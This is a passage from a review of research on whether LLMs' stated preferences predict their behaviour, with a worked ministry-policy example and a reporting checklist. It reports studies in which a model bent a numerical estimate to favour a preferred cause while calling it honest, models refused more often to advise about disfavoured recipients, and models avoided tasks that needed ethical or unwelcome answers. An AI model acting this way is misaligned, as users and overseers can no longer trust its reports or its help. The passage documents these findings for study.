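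This produced 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also tried three other changes to the prompt to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
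| Instruction to make a maximum effort | no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to try hard worked in 25. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the 51.2% win rate to about 50.6%, so any average effect on these tasks must be very small.

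The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. The models had room to improve, since telling them to try hard raised quality. They also registered the promised outcomes, since harmful ones made their writing worse. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to larger gaps in quality, though in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. The researchers attribute this to policy proposals, where models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked but no better for policies they liked.

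Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's choices between described outcomes don't reveal "desires" of the kind that motivate people and animals. They add that a troubling ranking, such as valuing some nationalities above others, therefore isn't necessarily a safety concern. They don't claim to have shown that models have no desires, and they didn't test the latest frontier models.

The result supports the point about effort better than the point about safety. A civil servant who cares about equality may translate a document equally well whoever pays for it, and still recommend the more equal budget. Developers train models to do good work for every user, which could produce the same pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the ministry's agent would choose package B over A when the choice is part of its job.

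### Advice, forecasts and costly choices

Models' preferences predict the advice they give. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models rank possible recipients of donations. In separate sessions, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support, and the two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is a modest test of whether preferences carry over to other behaviour, because both tasks involve choosing between the same two recipients. The correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91 when the task was to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, which is closer to the ministry's budget. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

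The link was much weaker when the models had to answer questions correctly to win money for a recipient. On a reading test, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient would benefit, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that improved was 88.9% accurate for its least preferred recipients and only 89.5% for its most preferred. On longer tasks with web search and code, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they tested too few cases to detect a small one. They suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences during these tasks, or that the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to affect the work.

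A model's preferences can also distort its answers when they are hard to verify. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. The model started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

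The previous sections used an agent's forecasts to separate its beliefs from its values, but an agent that dislikes an emergency law might forecast a smaller fall in unrest for that reason. To check, the analyst can tell the agent in one version that the ministry will adopt the law if the forecast fall is more than 3 percentage points, and in another that it will adopt the law if the forecast fall is less than 3 points. An honest forecast should be the same in both.

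Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory experiment in which models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This appears to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result, but persisting with a difficult transfer is a different kind of effort from polishing an essay. The evidence doesn't support the claim that models' preferences never affect how hard they work.

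In some studies, a model's choice has consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models avoided questions that asked for ethical judgments and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If the ministry's agent could pick its own assignments, it might therefore put off evaluating a minister's failing programme. But these are preferences about work, and they don't show what kind of society a model favours. It is also unclear whether doing a tedious task is a burden to a model.

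A sacrifice is easier to interpret when it sets back the agent's own assignment. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model had a list of items to buy and could transfer money to another agent. It had $137 more than it needed, so it could give that much away and still buy everything on its list. The researchers counted only transfers of at least $1,987, which paid for the other agent's whole list and forced the giver to drop at least one item of its own.

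Opus made this sacrifice in 45% of sessions when the other agent was also Opus and in 21% when it was a different model. Grok never made it for another Grok, but did in 24% of sessions with other models. The recipients wrote their own requests, so the difference may come from how they asked. Even so, a single rate of generosity for either model would poorly predict how it treats a particular partner.

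### A missing value or a value with limits

Suppose the ministry's agent gives up growth for equality when it chooses packages, but spends almost nothing on equality when it manages a department's budget. It may not value equality, and may have chosen packages based on some other feature of the questions. Or it may value equality when it advises on national policy, but put efficiency first when it manages a department.

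Some evidence suggests that models' values depend on context in this way. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured autonomy when the prompt presented a medical decision as the patient's, the patient's welfare when clinicians decided, and justice when a committee did. A test that used only committees would have missed the models' support for autonomy. The researchers worry that models are uncritically copying existing lines of authority, which would make the pattern predictable but not necessarily desirable.

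Human professions also have values with limits, which they write down as rules, and *ContextAdapt* (2026) collects such rules to test models. Doctors must keep patients' information confidential, but a foreseeable risk of serious harm can justify an exception. An observer who saw a doctor warn someone about a dangerous patient would therefore be wrong to conclude that the doctor doesn't value confidentiality. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality is worded much more absolutely.

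An analyst could use this explanation to excuse any failed prediction, so they should name the relevant context before running the second task. For example, the analyst might offer the agent the same packages in two roles and find a rate of 0.2 when it acts as an adviser and 0.05 when it acts as a manager. If the value depends on the role, the agent's budgets should imply roughly those rates in the same roles. If the budgets show no such pattern, or the rates change just as much with trivial rewording, the package choices probably didn't reflect a value that the ministry can rely on.

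The analyst also needs to check that the second task can detect the value. One way to do this is to keep the request fixed and change only which value the instructions put first, as *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) does with 16 pairs of values, including harmlessness and autonomy. If the agent's budgets stay the same when the instructions put equality first, the task can't show whether the agent values equality without being told to.

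Setting a model's values by instruction can have large effects. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, and the population quickly collapsed when the instructions removed benevolence. But even an explicit instruction may not show up equally in every task. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. In the second game, restraint could protect both the resource and the model's own earnings, which may have made the two motives hard to tell apart.

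For open-weight models, the analyst can also look for evidence in the model's internal activity. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes training a simple detector, called a probe, to predict a model's preferences from that activity. A probe might succeed only by detecting a topic the model likes, such as mathematics. Such a probe should fail if a new context changes which tasks the model prefers, whereas one that tracks the model's evaluation of the tasks should still work. If a probe trained on the agent's package choices also predicted its budgets in both roles, that would favour the explanation that the value depends on context.

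### A checklist for reporting priorities

A claim such as "this model puts equality before growth" needs enough detail for someone else to test it. The last column of the table uses invented results to show what an analyst might report for the ministry's agent.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and ranges | the definition, unit and range of each metric | yearly growth in income per head over ten years, 0% to 4%; Gini after taxes and benefits, 0.25 to 0.45 |
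| Wording | the model version, full instructions, role and permitted answers | adviser to a ministry; goals in random order; "equally good" and "can't compare" allowed |
| Repeated runs | the number of fresh sessions, the order of options and the uncertainty | 20 sessions per pair in each order; rate of 0.2, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Consistency | whether one ranking fits the choices, and how often random choices would pass | one ranking fits as well as several; random choices pass 1% of the time |
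| Competency | results when the agent pursues only one goal | at least 95% of the best possible result on each goal |
| Beliefs | the effects stated in the prompt, or the agent's own forecasts | packages state all effects; separate sessions supply forecasts for the budget task |
| Transfer | a prediction for another task, made in advance, and the result | predicted 50% of the budget for equality; the agent spent 46% as adviser and 15% as manager |

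Beliefs matter most when the agent chooses under uncertainty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then fit the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities, so a model that chooses cautiously because it thinks a bad outcome is likely doesn't automatically look risk-averse.

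Evidence that priorities carry over to other behaviour should also come from the model whose priorities were inferred. The *LitmusValues* study by Chiu and colleagues links value rankings to behaviour on an outside safety benchmark. Slama and colleagues point out that this is a correlation across models, as is the link between equality scores and political slant in the previous section. Such a correlation can help a buyer compare models, but it doesn't show that one model's ranking predicts its own choices from task to task.

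The example in the table wouldn't justify the original claim. Over these ranges, a rate of 0.2 gives the two goals equal weight, so the interval of 0.14 to 0.26 doesn't show which goal has more weight. The analyst could instead report that this version of the model, acting as an adviser, gives up between 0.14 and 0.26 points of growth per Gini point, and that this rate predicted its budgets as an adviser but not as a manager.
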